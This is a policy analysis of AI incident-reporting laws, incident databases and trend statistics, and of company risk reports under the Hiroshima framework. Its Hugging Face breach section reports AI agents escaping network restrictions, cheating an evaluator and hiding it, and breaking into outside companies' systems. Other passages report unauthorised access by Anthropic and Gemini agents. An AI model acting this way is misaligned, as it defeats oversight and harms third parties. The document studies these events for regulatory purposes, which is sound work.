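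California's deception clause is the only one of its clauses that does not require harm. If a model disabled its developer's monitoring but was caught before it did any damage, the incident could therefore be reportable in California but not under the EU's definition. If a chatbot revealed thousands of people's medical records, the incident could be reportable in the EU as an infringement of fundamental rights, but it would fit none of California's clauses.

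New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report.

| | EU: general-purpose models (AI Act, Article 55) | EU: high-risk systems (AI Act, Article 73) | California (SB 53) and New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) |
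|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models |
| Kinds of harm | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The same | Death or injury after interference with model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer |
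| Near misses | No | No | Only dangerous deception |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. New York: 72 hours |
| Recipient | EU AI Office | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | California: Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases. New York: state authorities |
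| Publication | No duty to share lessons with other developers | The same | California: a report to the legislature and governor, without trade secrets or sensitive security details |

The laws also differ in which models they cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore have to report an incident to the EU but not to California, however severe the harm.

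California also accepts reports from the public, as the law firm O'Melveny notes in its summary of SB 53. These reports could reveal incidents that a developer has missed or prefers not to mention.

### Which EU duties apply now

The reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already applies. The AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission, has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but a 2025 code of practice sets staged deadlines for companies that have signed it.

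It is less clear what companies must report about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, count Article 73, with its deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days, as binding and in force at the end of July 2026. They also describe an amendment in the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that revises the AI Act, directing a defined class of providers to report to the AI Office instead of national authorities, with the same deadlines. But the Commission had proposed the Omnibus partly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. As long as those rules are on hold, Article 73 can be in force but apply to few or no systems, so its deadlines are a poor guide to what companies must do now.

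### The Hugging Face breach

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), the UN Panel's first thematic brief, describes how agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July 2026. They communicated across test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. No human directed the individual steps. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents were essentially trying to steal the answers to their test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

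The breach was probably an AI incident under the OECD's definition, which covers harm that arises while a company is developing a system. One can reasonably call a break-in at another company harm to property. It is harder to call the breach a serious incident, since nobody has reported deaths, injuries or lasting damage to infrastructure.

The AI Act's clauses on health and infrastructure do not seem to fit either. The clause on fundamental rights could apply if the agents had exposed personal data, but Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not. That leaves serious harm to property, but it is debatable whether intrusion into a company's servers harms property and how costly the harm must be to count as serious.

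Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Fischer and Presta say that the definition arguably does not cover it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Commission guidelines support Herbosch's conclusion because they count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

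It is also unclear whether the duty covers models that a company is still testing. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that American and European rules include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which suggests that the existing rules do not clearly cover them.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach, but the AI Office found its information insufficient and asked for more, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office sent a similar request to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews described the companies' original disclosures as voluntary, so OpenAI may have reported the breach without conceding that it had to.

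OpenAI was less forthcoming about another security incident, RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. The Act does not make clear how severe an event must be before it has to be reported, so companies can decide such cases for themselves until the Commission or a court contradicts them.

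California's law is clearer, and the breach falls outside three of its four clauses. Interference with model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, which excludes the breach even under the UN Panel's broad definition, by which people have lost control once they can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down a system that acts on its own. The harm was also far too small to count as a catastrophic risk that had materialised.

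The deception clause is harder to rule out. The agents tried to conceal their cheating and evaded OpenAI's controls. The law exempts tests designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI was testing for hacking skill. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. The exemption therefore probably does not apply, and whether the clause requires a report depends on whether the behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The UN Panel's brief could support the view that it did, since it treats the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings of how humans might lose control of AI.

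State officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law allows this judgement because it does not say how to measure an increase in catastrophic risk. New York's law was not yet in effect, but it would raise the same difficulty. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the American definition.

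The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators, including METR. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the breach (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). The state could sue OpenAI over an event that its own emergency officials believed the company had not been required to report. A lawsuit can hold a company accountable, but it depends on the facts becoming known by other means.

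SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They can submit it confidentially. The summary might alert officials to weak controls before a breach, but it describes what the company expects to go wrong, and OpenAI did not expect this incident.

### When the clock starts, and who must report

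Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. If a reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, OpenAI's could not have started until it made that connection. Hugging Face had the earliest evidence, but the duties in the table fall on the companies that provide or develop the AI. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator, which would shorten the delay.

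Developers may also want to understand an incident before they report it. When one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month before notifying the government by email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of completing its internal investigation first. A rule could prevent such delays by requiring a brief notice within days and a full account later. Regulators would receive some false alarms, but victims would have more time to protect themselves.

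Incidents can also occur during an outside evaluator's tests. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by another laboratory. Google told the public only after nearly two months, when a newspaper asked for comment. AISI (2026) recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten runs of its own tests. Laws that place the reporting duty on the developer work badly in such cases, because the evaluator holds the logs and the developer may not know what happened. Requiring both to report, and allowing them to file jointly, would close this gap.

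The choice of definition also reflects a view of what went wrong. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise the UN Panel for treating the breach mainly as a failure of the model's alignment. They see it as a failure of corporate oversight, for which company liability is an established remedy. The Panel does say in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, but it considers the agents' behaviour the graver concern. California's deception clause requires officials to take a position on the cause, since a breach due only to careless network settings would not qualify. A definition based on what happened, such as "an AI agent entered another organisation's systems without permission", would cover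 the breach on either view, and officials could investigate the cause afterwards.

### Twenty jurisdictions

Most countries have fewer rules to draw on than California or the EU. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. The 20 included the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States or China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills, using the same search terms for each jurisdiction. They recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting. They marked a provision as absent only after completing the search, and asked outside experts to check the findings for each jurisdiction.

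The 101 documents reviewed contained 382 provisions, of which only 22% were in binding law. Just 27 provisions imposed or recommended a duty to report serious incidents. Eight jurisdictions had no such provision: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had none of their own but are subject to the EU's.

Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the other is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with their own use of generative AI. Among the 20 jurisdictions, only the EU requires AI providers to report serious incidents.

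Some countries use reporting channels they built for other purposes. South Korea has a binding general law on AI, but the only incident reporting the researchers found there is in voluntary guidance for financial companies. Two of India's provisions use the six-hour deadline of its cyber-incident system. Using an existing channel saves time because the authority already knows the companies and has powers over them. But the channel's original reporting criteria still apply, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported, even if it does serious harm.

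The study also found no body whose job is to combine reports from different providers. Suppose three companies' models all give the same dangerous medical advice, and each company finds a few cases of moderate harm. None of them has a serious incident to report, and no authority sees that the cases belong together. Schwab and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act that found the same gap in those laws. According to the UN Panel's brief, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Combining reports would also require authorities to exchange them across borders, with safeguards for confidential information.

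The researchers chose the jurisdictions to cover a varied set, so the 22% figure does not describe the world as a whole. They counted one provision per section of a document, which gives long documents more weight. They studied the text of the rules and did not check whether anyone follows them. They also built their framework partly from the AI Act, which helps the EU score well.

Schwab and colleagues found no document that imposes a binding duty to report near misses. But their method recorded only duties that apply after serious harm, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell a country with no near-miss duty from one whose duty fell outside the study. They did find two non-binding rules that apply before harm occurs. The EU's code of practice defines near misses but lets the provider decide whether one is important enough to act on. Under South Korea's financial guidance, companies should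 report as soon as they fear that an incident with wider consequences may occur.

### The OECD's common framework

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria that countries can use to describe incidents in a shared report format. It uses the OECD's broad definition of an incident and is meant to help policymakers identify high-risk systems, assess current and emerging risks, and judge how AI affects people and the planet.

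The framework leaves countries free to adapt their responses to their own policies and laws. Each can decide who must report, which incidents they must report, how soon and to whom, and what happens to a company that fails to do so. Two countries could therefore both follow the framework and produce very different incident totals. One might require reports from every hospital that uses AI, while the other might rely on voluntary reports.

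Even so, a shared form would make individual reports easier to compare. If the Hugging Face breach had led to reports in both Brussels and Sacramento, readers could at least have checked whether they listed the same dates, systems and harms. A shared form doesn't help when the law requires no report, and California's officials decided that the law required none in this case.

### One definition or several?

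The main argument for a shared definition is comparability. If France reports 40 serious incidents and California reports 3, readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from their legal definitions. A single definition would remove that source of confusion, although the two might still differ in how many incidents they notice. Developers would also no longer have to judge the same event under several laws during the first hours of an emergency. Sidhu and colleagues regard conflicting definitions as a more serious problem than conflicting classification systems. A database can classify an incident in several ways at once, but a definition determines whether a company has a legal duty to report it.

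But legislators want reports for different reasons. California wants early warning of catastrophes, and reports about biased hiring software would not help its emergency officials. A bank supervisor needs to hear about small failures that could spread through the financial system. A single threshold would be too low for one of them or too high for the other. Adopting one definition everywhere also risks fixing a poor one in place. The OECD was still calling "AI incident" an emerging term in 2024, and all three definitions predate the summer in which agents broke into other companies' systems. Governments that try different definitions can learn which ones miss important events.

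The better solution is probably for authorities to record the same facts about each incident, such as the type and severity of harm, whether the harm occurred or was narrowly avoided, and whether the model was in training, in testing or in public use. Each law could still require reports of different incidents, depending on what its authority needs to know.

Suppose two countries each have 100 events in a year: 60 near misses, 30 cases of minor harm and 10 of serious harm. If one country requires reports only of serious harm and the other requires reports of all three, the first receives 10 reports and the second receives 100. If both record severity the same way, readers can pick out the 10 serious cases in the second country's reports and see that the two countries had the same number. But they can't recover the first country's other 90 events, so they can compare the countries only on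 serious harm, which both laws cover.

This favours a broad minimum for what developers must report, including near misses and incidents during testing, as GovAI recommends. A broad minimum would produce more reports, however, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that staff already have to sort through many automated alerts to find real incidents, and that it is unclear what counts as a near miss. An agent that gets into another company's network surely warrants a report even if it takes nothing, but one that tries to bypass an access control and gives up may not. A short list of reportable events would be easier to apply than a general phrase like "could have caused harm", though legislators would have to update it as new kinds of agent misbehaviour emerged.

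A government can also accept compliance with another government's reporting rules, even if the two sets of rules are worded differently. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows California to designate federal incident-reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. A developer could then follow one set of rules for both governments. This would be harder to arrange between California and the EU, because each requires reports of some events that the other leaves out.

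## What do counts of AI incidents show?

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists this 55% increase among its main findings, and commentators often quote it. AI systems may have become more harmful, but the count would also have risen if more people had used the same systems, journalists had written more about AI failures, or the database's editors had searched harder.

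### Where the cases come from

Authorities rarely have to publish the incident reports they receive, so the best-known counts rely mainly on news. For the AI Incident Database, volunteers submit mostly news articles, and editors decide which articles describe an incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, report that 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submitted articles they happened to come across, so the total depends partly on what about a hundred people read and in which languages.

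The OECD's monitor is automated and, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. This method finds far more cases than the AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues compared the two collections in 2026. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

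Both collections miss most of the harm that AI does. For a case to be counted, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to somebody who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as falling within its definition. If a case has an 80% chance of passing each of these six steps, it has a 26% chance of being counted. If the chance is 50% at each step, fewer than 2% of cases are counted. Nobody knows the real figures, but they surely differ by kind of harm. When an American chatbot produces a shocking reply and the exchange goes viral, the case is likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without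 anyone having identified the pattern.

Editors can fill some of these gaps, but this changes the totals for past years. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes searching news and fact-checking sites in southeastern Europe for cases that the AI Incident Database had missed. The new entries included an apparently AI-made video from 2023 that misused the image of the footballer Luka Modrić, and Bulgarian advertisements for joint-pain products from 2024. Adding the advertisements in 2026 raised the total for 2024. Stanford HAI warns that its figures may differ from the database's current ones for this reason.

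The number of new entries is an even worse guide to harm in a given period, because it depends on when editors added the cases, and many of the events happened earlier. Atherton logged 101 new entries between August and October 2025, and the August 2026 roundup lists 148 for May to July.

### Exposure, harm and reporting

The number of reports depends on three factors:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting propensity

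Reporting propensity is the share of real incidents that someone notices and reports. Suppose two countries use the same kind of chatbot, with the number of users as the measure of exposure.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 20 million |
| Harms per million users | 2 | 6 |
| Actual harms | 100 | 120 |
| Share reported | 40% | 10% |
| Reports | 40 | 12 |
| Reports per million users | 0.8 | 0.6 |

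Country B's harm rate is three times Country A's, but Country B reports less than a third as many incidents. Country A still looks worse when the reports are divided by the number of users. To compare the countries, a reader also needs to know how many incidents go unreported in each.

By the same identity, the rise from 233 to 362 incidents is compatible with either a fall or a rise in harm per use. If the use of AI doubled and reporting propensity rose by a fifth, harm per use fell by about 35%. If use grew by only a fifth and reporting propensity stayed the same, harm per use rose by about 30%.

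The OECD tries to allow for growing interest in AI by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related news events. In a conference talk in January, the OECD (2026) reported that this share was stable even though the number of incidents was rising. It now states on the web page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that the share has fallen. This is useful evidence against treating the raw count as a measure of danger, but the amount of AI news is a poor substitute for exposure to AI. More coverage of chip makers' profits, for example, would lower the share without making anyone safer. The AI Incident Database's criteria page offers a better model from aviation, where deaths are measured per passenger mile, a unit of actual use. By that measure, they have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

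### What counts as one incident?

The identity assumes that each real incident produces at most one entry, which is often untrue of the OECD's monitor. The monitor gathers articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A death that leads to a lawsuit months later and a settlement the following year may therefore be counted as three incidents. Duplicates can also arise within a day. On 4 December 2026, the monitor listed two hazards about the same fall in Bitcoin's price, set off by investors' fears about AI and encryption.

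Other entries combine many harms. One, also from 4 December, covers AI-enabled fraud throughout Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year, and counts as one incident. An attempt to defraud an 81-year-old man in Taiwan with AI-generated pictures also counts as one incident, although bank staff and police stopped it before he lost any money. By the OECD's own definition, the attempt should arguably have been classified as a hazard, because the harm did not occur.

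The AI Incident Database does more to prevent duplicates. As TIME explains, it merges reports of the same event into one entry. But editors still have to decide what counts as a single event. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 1,000 people through five companies' apps, editors could record one faulty model, five faulty products or 1,000 harms. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem in the field. Any of these choices can be reasonable, but a trend means little if editors change their rule partway through.

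Totals for a particular kind of incident also depend on the classification scheme, or taxonomy. The AI Incident Database hosts several, including one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that sorts incidents by the harm they did. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, sorts them by what the system was for, which technology it used and why it failed. The MIT taxonomies cover causes and areas of risk. A wrongful arrest after a false face match could be a human-rights violation in the first scheme and a face-recognition failure in the second. Both labels are correct, but adding figures from the two schemes would not give a meaningful total. Sidhu and colleagues also found that no scheme had been applied to the whole database, so a percentage based on one of them may describe only the classified cases.

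Classifying incidents by cause is especially hard from public sources. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that incident databases usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning, which could show why it acted as it did. Sorting incidents into even a simple list of categories requires judgement. Atherton's roundup of 109 new cases counts 7 failures of AI agents and similar software at work, and 5 cases of hacking or other malicious use, some of which also involved agents. The number of agent incidents could therefore be from 7 to 12.

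### A framework for asking about trends

Mengesha and colleagues propose replacing the general question of whether AI incidents are increasing with much narrower "monitoring questions". Each has four parts, abbreviated SORT: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" To write one, analysts must decide, for example, whether they are counting users, conversations or deaths.

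Analysts then estimate harm and exposure separately in two periods, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes. At Tier 2, they combine several partial sources. If these cannot support even a rough estimate, they ask experts for a plausible range (Tier 3). They abstain (Tier 4) if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. The final answer is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates.

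The two trends together give one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain or nearly flat, the question is "unclassifiable". Declining to classify it keeps readers from mistaking a lack of data for a lack of harm, and shows governments where they need better data.

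The labels describe direction but not scale. Harm labelled "Mitigating" can be large and growing if exposure grows faster than safety improves. Mengesha and colleagues read this trajectory as a sign that safeguards are working, but harm per user can also fall without any change to the product if its use spreads from vulnerable people to the general public.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The framework's main case study is about conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, included the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

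Mengesha and colleagues first used a language model to search the AI Incident Database. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one suicide, and twelve for 2025, with an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Almost all of this apparent increase in harms came from two composite entries. One concerned OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Only six of the twelve 2025 entries described individual cases.

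The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing composite entries and duplicates, the researchers found one case in 2024 and three in 2025. The nearly tenfold increase in entries was therefore based on only four cases across both years.

Because these counts were only a lower limit, the researchers built their main estimates from other sources. They started with the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, the share of them in the United States and ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share to every chatbot in both years gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million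 in 2025.

To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's tests of how its models respond in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. These rates give about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to about 33%. The trajectory is "Mitigating", even though there were an estimated 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024.

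The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values within those ranges. With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and hardly changes in the rest. The researchers treat the difference between the first two figures, about 68%, as the weight of evidence for any trajectory at all, and label the remainder unclassifiable. The published result is 58.6% Mitigating, 9.8% Escalating and 31.6% Unclassifiable.

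These percentages look more precise than they are, because the factors of two and 1.5 are rough guesses. If the factor for harm were three, the same calculation would give about 39% Mitigating and 49% Unclassifiable.

The calculation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. Overestimating the number of conversations in a year by half would overestimate the harm by half too, leaving the rate unchanged. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on the shares of 60%, 20% and 8%, which come from one company's tests of its own models. OpenAI published no figure for models older than GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the estimate for early 2024 is an assumption. The tests used difficult conversations, so the true number of harmful responses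 may be well below 2.4 and 4 million.

Applying OpenAI's results to its competitors is another weakness, but probably a smaller one. If other companies' chatbots had handled 30% of the conversations in 2025 and had not improved at all, the share of bad responses would still have fallen from 60% to about 41%. An average can also hide a worsening problem among teenagers, who feature in most of the publicised suicides and often use chatbots that play characters. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers or these chatbots separately.

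The framework works better where the law requires reports. American regulators received 537 reports of relevant crashes involving autonomous vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Over the same period, the estimated distance these vehicles drove rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per mile fell by about 42%. The method gives 91% for "Mitigating". But no official source gave the distance, so the researchers estimated it from an industry association's annual figures and from milestones that the robotaxi company Waymo had announced on social media.

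They abstained on three other questions:

- **Cyberattacks on large financial firms.** Verizon's yearly report on data breaches showed a fall from 117 to 50 at large firms, but a rise from 927 to 1,300 in the sector as a whole. The organisations that supply its data change from year to year, and firms tend to deal with failed attacks privately.
- **Wrongful arrests after false face matches.** Lawsuits and news reports reveal a few cases a year, but nobody keeps a complete count of the searches that state and local police run.
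- **Investment scams with deepfakes.** Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of victims of consumer fraud complain to an official body or a Better Business Bureau, and nobody knows how many people the scammers approached.

Two of these questions involve deliberate attacks, which are hard to put into rates because attackers do not report how often they try.

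### Does reporting bias stay the same?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If a database captures 10% of incidents in each of two years, entries grow at the same rate as incidents. If it captures 10% in the first year and 15% in the second, entries rise by half even when the number of incidents stays the same. A similar change could explain nearly all of the 55% increase in the AI Incident Database.

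There are good reasons to doubt that the bias is stable. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted media reports into 14 themes and found that some had a growing share of coverage, some had a shrinking share and others attracted attention intermittently. Some of these shifts may reflect changes in harm, but probably not all of them do. TIME attributes part of the rise in incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database to increased media attention. Publicity can also affect later reporting. For example, after a widely covered lawsuit over a suicide, other families may look through a relative's chatbot conversations for the first time.

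The databases have also changed their methods. In November 2024 the OECD replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models. It has been reclassifying earlier events in the same way, but until it finishes, a graph that spans that date may combine two methods. The AI Incident Database adds to its rules for accepting cases over time, and by searching for cases in southeastern Europe, it captured a larger share of those that occurred there.

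Delays in reporting have the opposite effect, because editors have had less time to find incidents from 2025 than from 2024. The gap between the two years could grow as they add older cases. The search tool of Mengesha and colleagues waits three months by default before comparing two periods. This helps with ordinary delays, but it would not have caught a Croatian case from 2023 that entered the database in 2026.

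Stanford HAI notes that both databases show a sharp increase in recorded incidents. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they were independent, but both rely on news and probably share many sources, so a surge of interest among journalists would raise both counts.

The share of incidents that get reported can sometimes be measured. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the American aviation authority's reporting systems. Epidemiologists often estimate such shares by comparing two lists. Suppose a news database contains 100 cases of a certain harm, a hospital register contains 50, and 20 cases appear in both. The news database has captured 20 of the hospital's 50 cases, or 40%, which suggests a total of about 250 cases. The method requires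 the lists to be independent. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database would overlap too much, making reporting look more complete than it is. Court records, hospital registers or companies' complaint files would be better second lists.

A simpler test is for editors to search the same Croatian and Bulgarian websites for cases from 2024 and 2025, using the same terms and the same delay. Any difference between the years would then be less likely to come from the editors' own efforts, though journalists' interest may still have changed.

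### The missing exposure data

Most of the data needed to calculate rates belongs to companies. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclose about the effects of their models after release. For the harms discussed here, the most useful figures would be these:

| Question | Exposure data needed | Who has it |
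|---|---|---|
| Are chatbots safer for suicidal users? | Conversations on the subject, by month, country, age group and model version | Chatbot companies |
| Are autonomous vehicles crashing less often? | Miles driven without a human driver, by month and place | Vehicle operators |
| How often does face recognition lead to a wrongful arrest? | Searches, and the arrests that followed | Software suppliers and police |
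| Are AI agents damaging fewer systems? | Tasks carried out, by type of task and level of access | Developers and their business customers |
| Are deepfake scams succeeding more often? | Scam attempts detected, including those blocked | Online platforms, telephone companies and banks |

Companies would also have to use the same units. OpenAI publishes its number of weekly users, while the available figures for Character.AI, the largest platform for chatbot characters, are monthly (28 million in 2024 and 45 million in 2025). Nobody can convert one into the other without knowing how often people return. Total users are also a weak measure of exposure to self-harm advice, because most people never raise the subject. Companies could publish monthly totals of conversations about self-harm without releasing anything users wrote.

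Those totals should come with the error rate of the software that finds the conversations. Among a million weekly users, OpenAI's figure of 0.15% amounts to 1,500 people. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would add about 1,000 people to the count. An update that removed these errors could make exposure appear to fall by 40% even though nothing about the users had changed. Running the old and new software on the same sample of conversations would show how much their counts differ.

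For harms that occur within a conversation, companies could have reviewers judge a random sample of conversations by a fixed standard. That would measure the harm rate directly, without depending on reports from victims or journalists. It would not work for harms that happen later and elsewhere. A company's records may show that its chatbot gave dangerous advice, but usually not whether the user acted on it, so researchers would still need evidence from hospitals, coroners and courts.

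## What can be compared across companies' risk reports?

Companies rarely publish the exposure data needed to calculate incident rates, but they publish a good deal about how they manage risk. Some of their reports are responses to a voluntary questionnaire, and others are required by a law or code of practice. Most describe procedures, so they are more useful for comparing what companies say they do than how dangerous their models are.

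### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD launched the Hiroshima reporting framework in February 2025 to monitor how organisations apply it. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and keeping information secure
- publishing information about AI systems
- internal governance and handling of incidents
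- labelling AI-made content and tracing its origin
- research and investment in safety
- advancing human and global interests, for example in health or education

Developers and deployers of advanced AI can take part if they are based in an eligible country, which generally means one that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. In January 2026, these rules still excluded organisations from Indonesia, Nigeria and several other countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process.

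The OECD publishes every report in full. Under the rules in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information, but someone else would probably have to find the inaccuracy first.

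### The first reports

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24 reports and draws on 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed or used the framework. The study was done for two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

The length of a report is a poor guide to how much risk an organisation has to manage. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. According to the appendix to Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft wrote 60 pages, OpenAI 30, Google 28 and Anthropic 10. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea wrote 14. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, wrote 43, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

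The reports also differed in scope. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one mainly covered specific models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two roles or took another approach. If one company states that it tests its models for misuse before release, and another describes such tests on one named model, a reader cannot tell whether the first tested its newest model or whether the second tested any of its others.

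Few reports contained numbers. Many organisations described red teaming, in which testers attack a company's own system to find weaknesses, but they rarely gave error rates or test scores. A company that spent two days on red teaming and one that spent six months could both report doing it. Most organisations also did not clearly distinguish measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. These gaps were partly due to the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how.

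About a third of the organisations linked extensively to other documents, sometimes to add detail and sometimes in place of an answer. If a company later edits a linked page, its report changes but keeps the same date, so readers can no longer tell what the company said in 2025. Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny, which could have given the most detailed answers, sometimes gave less detail and pointed to their own policy documents instead. Anthropic's ten-page report therefore does not show that it discloses less than Microsoft overall.

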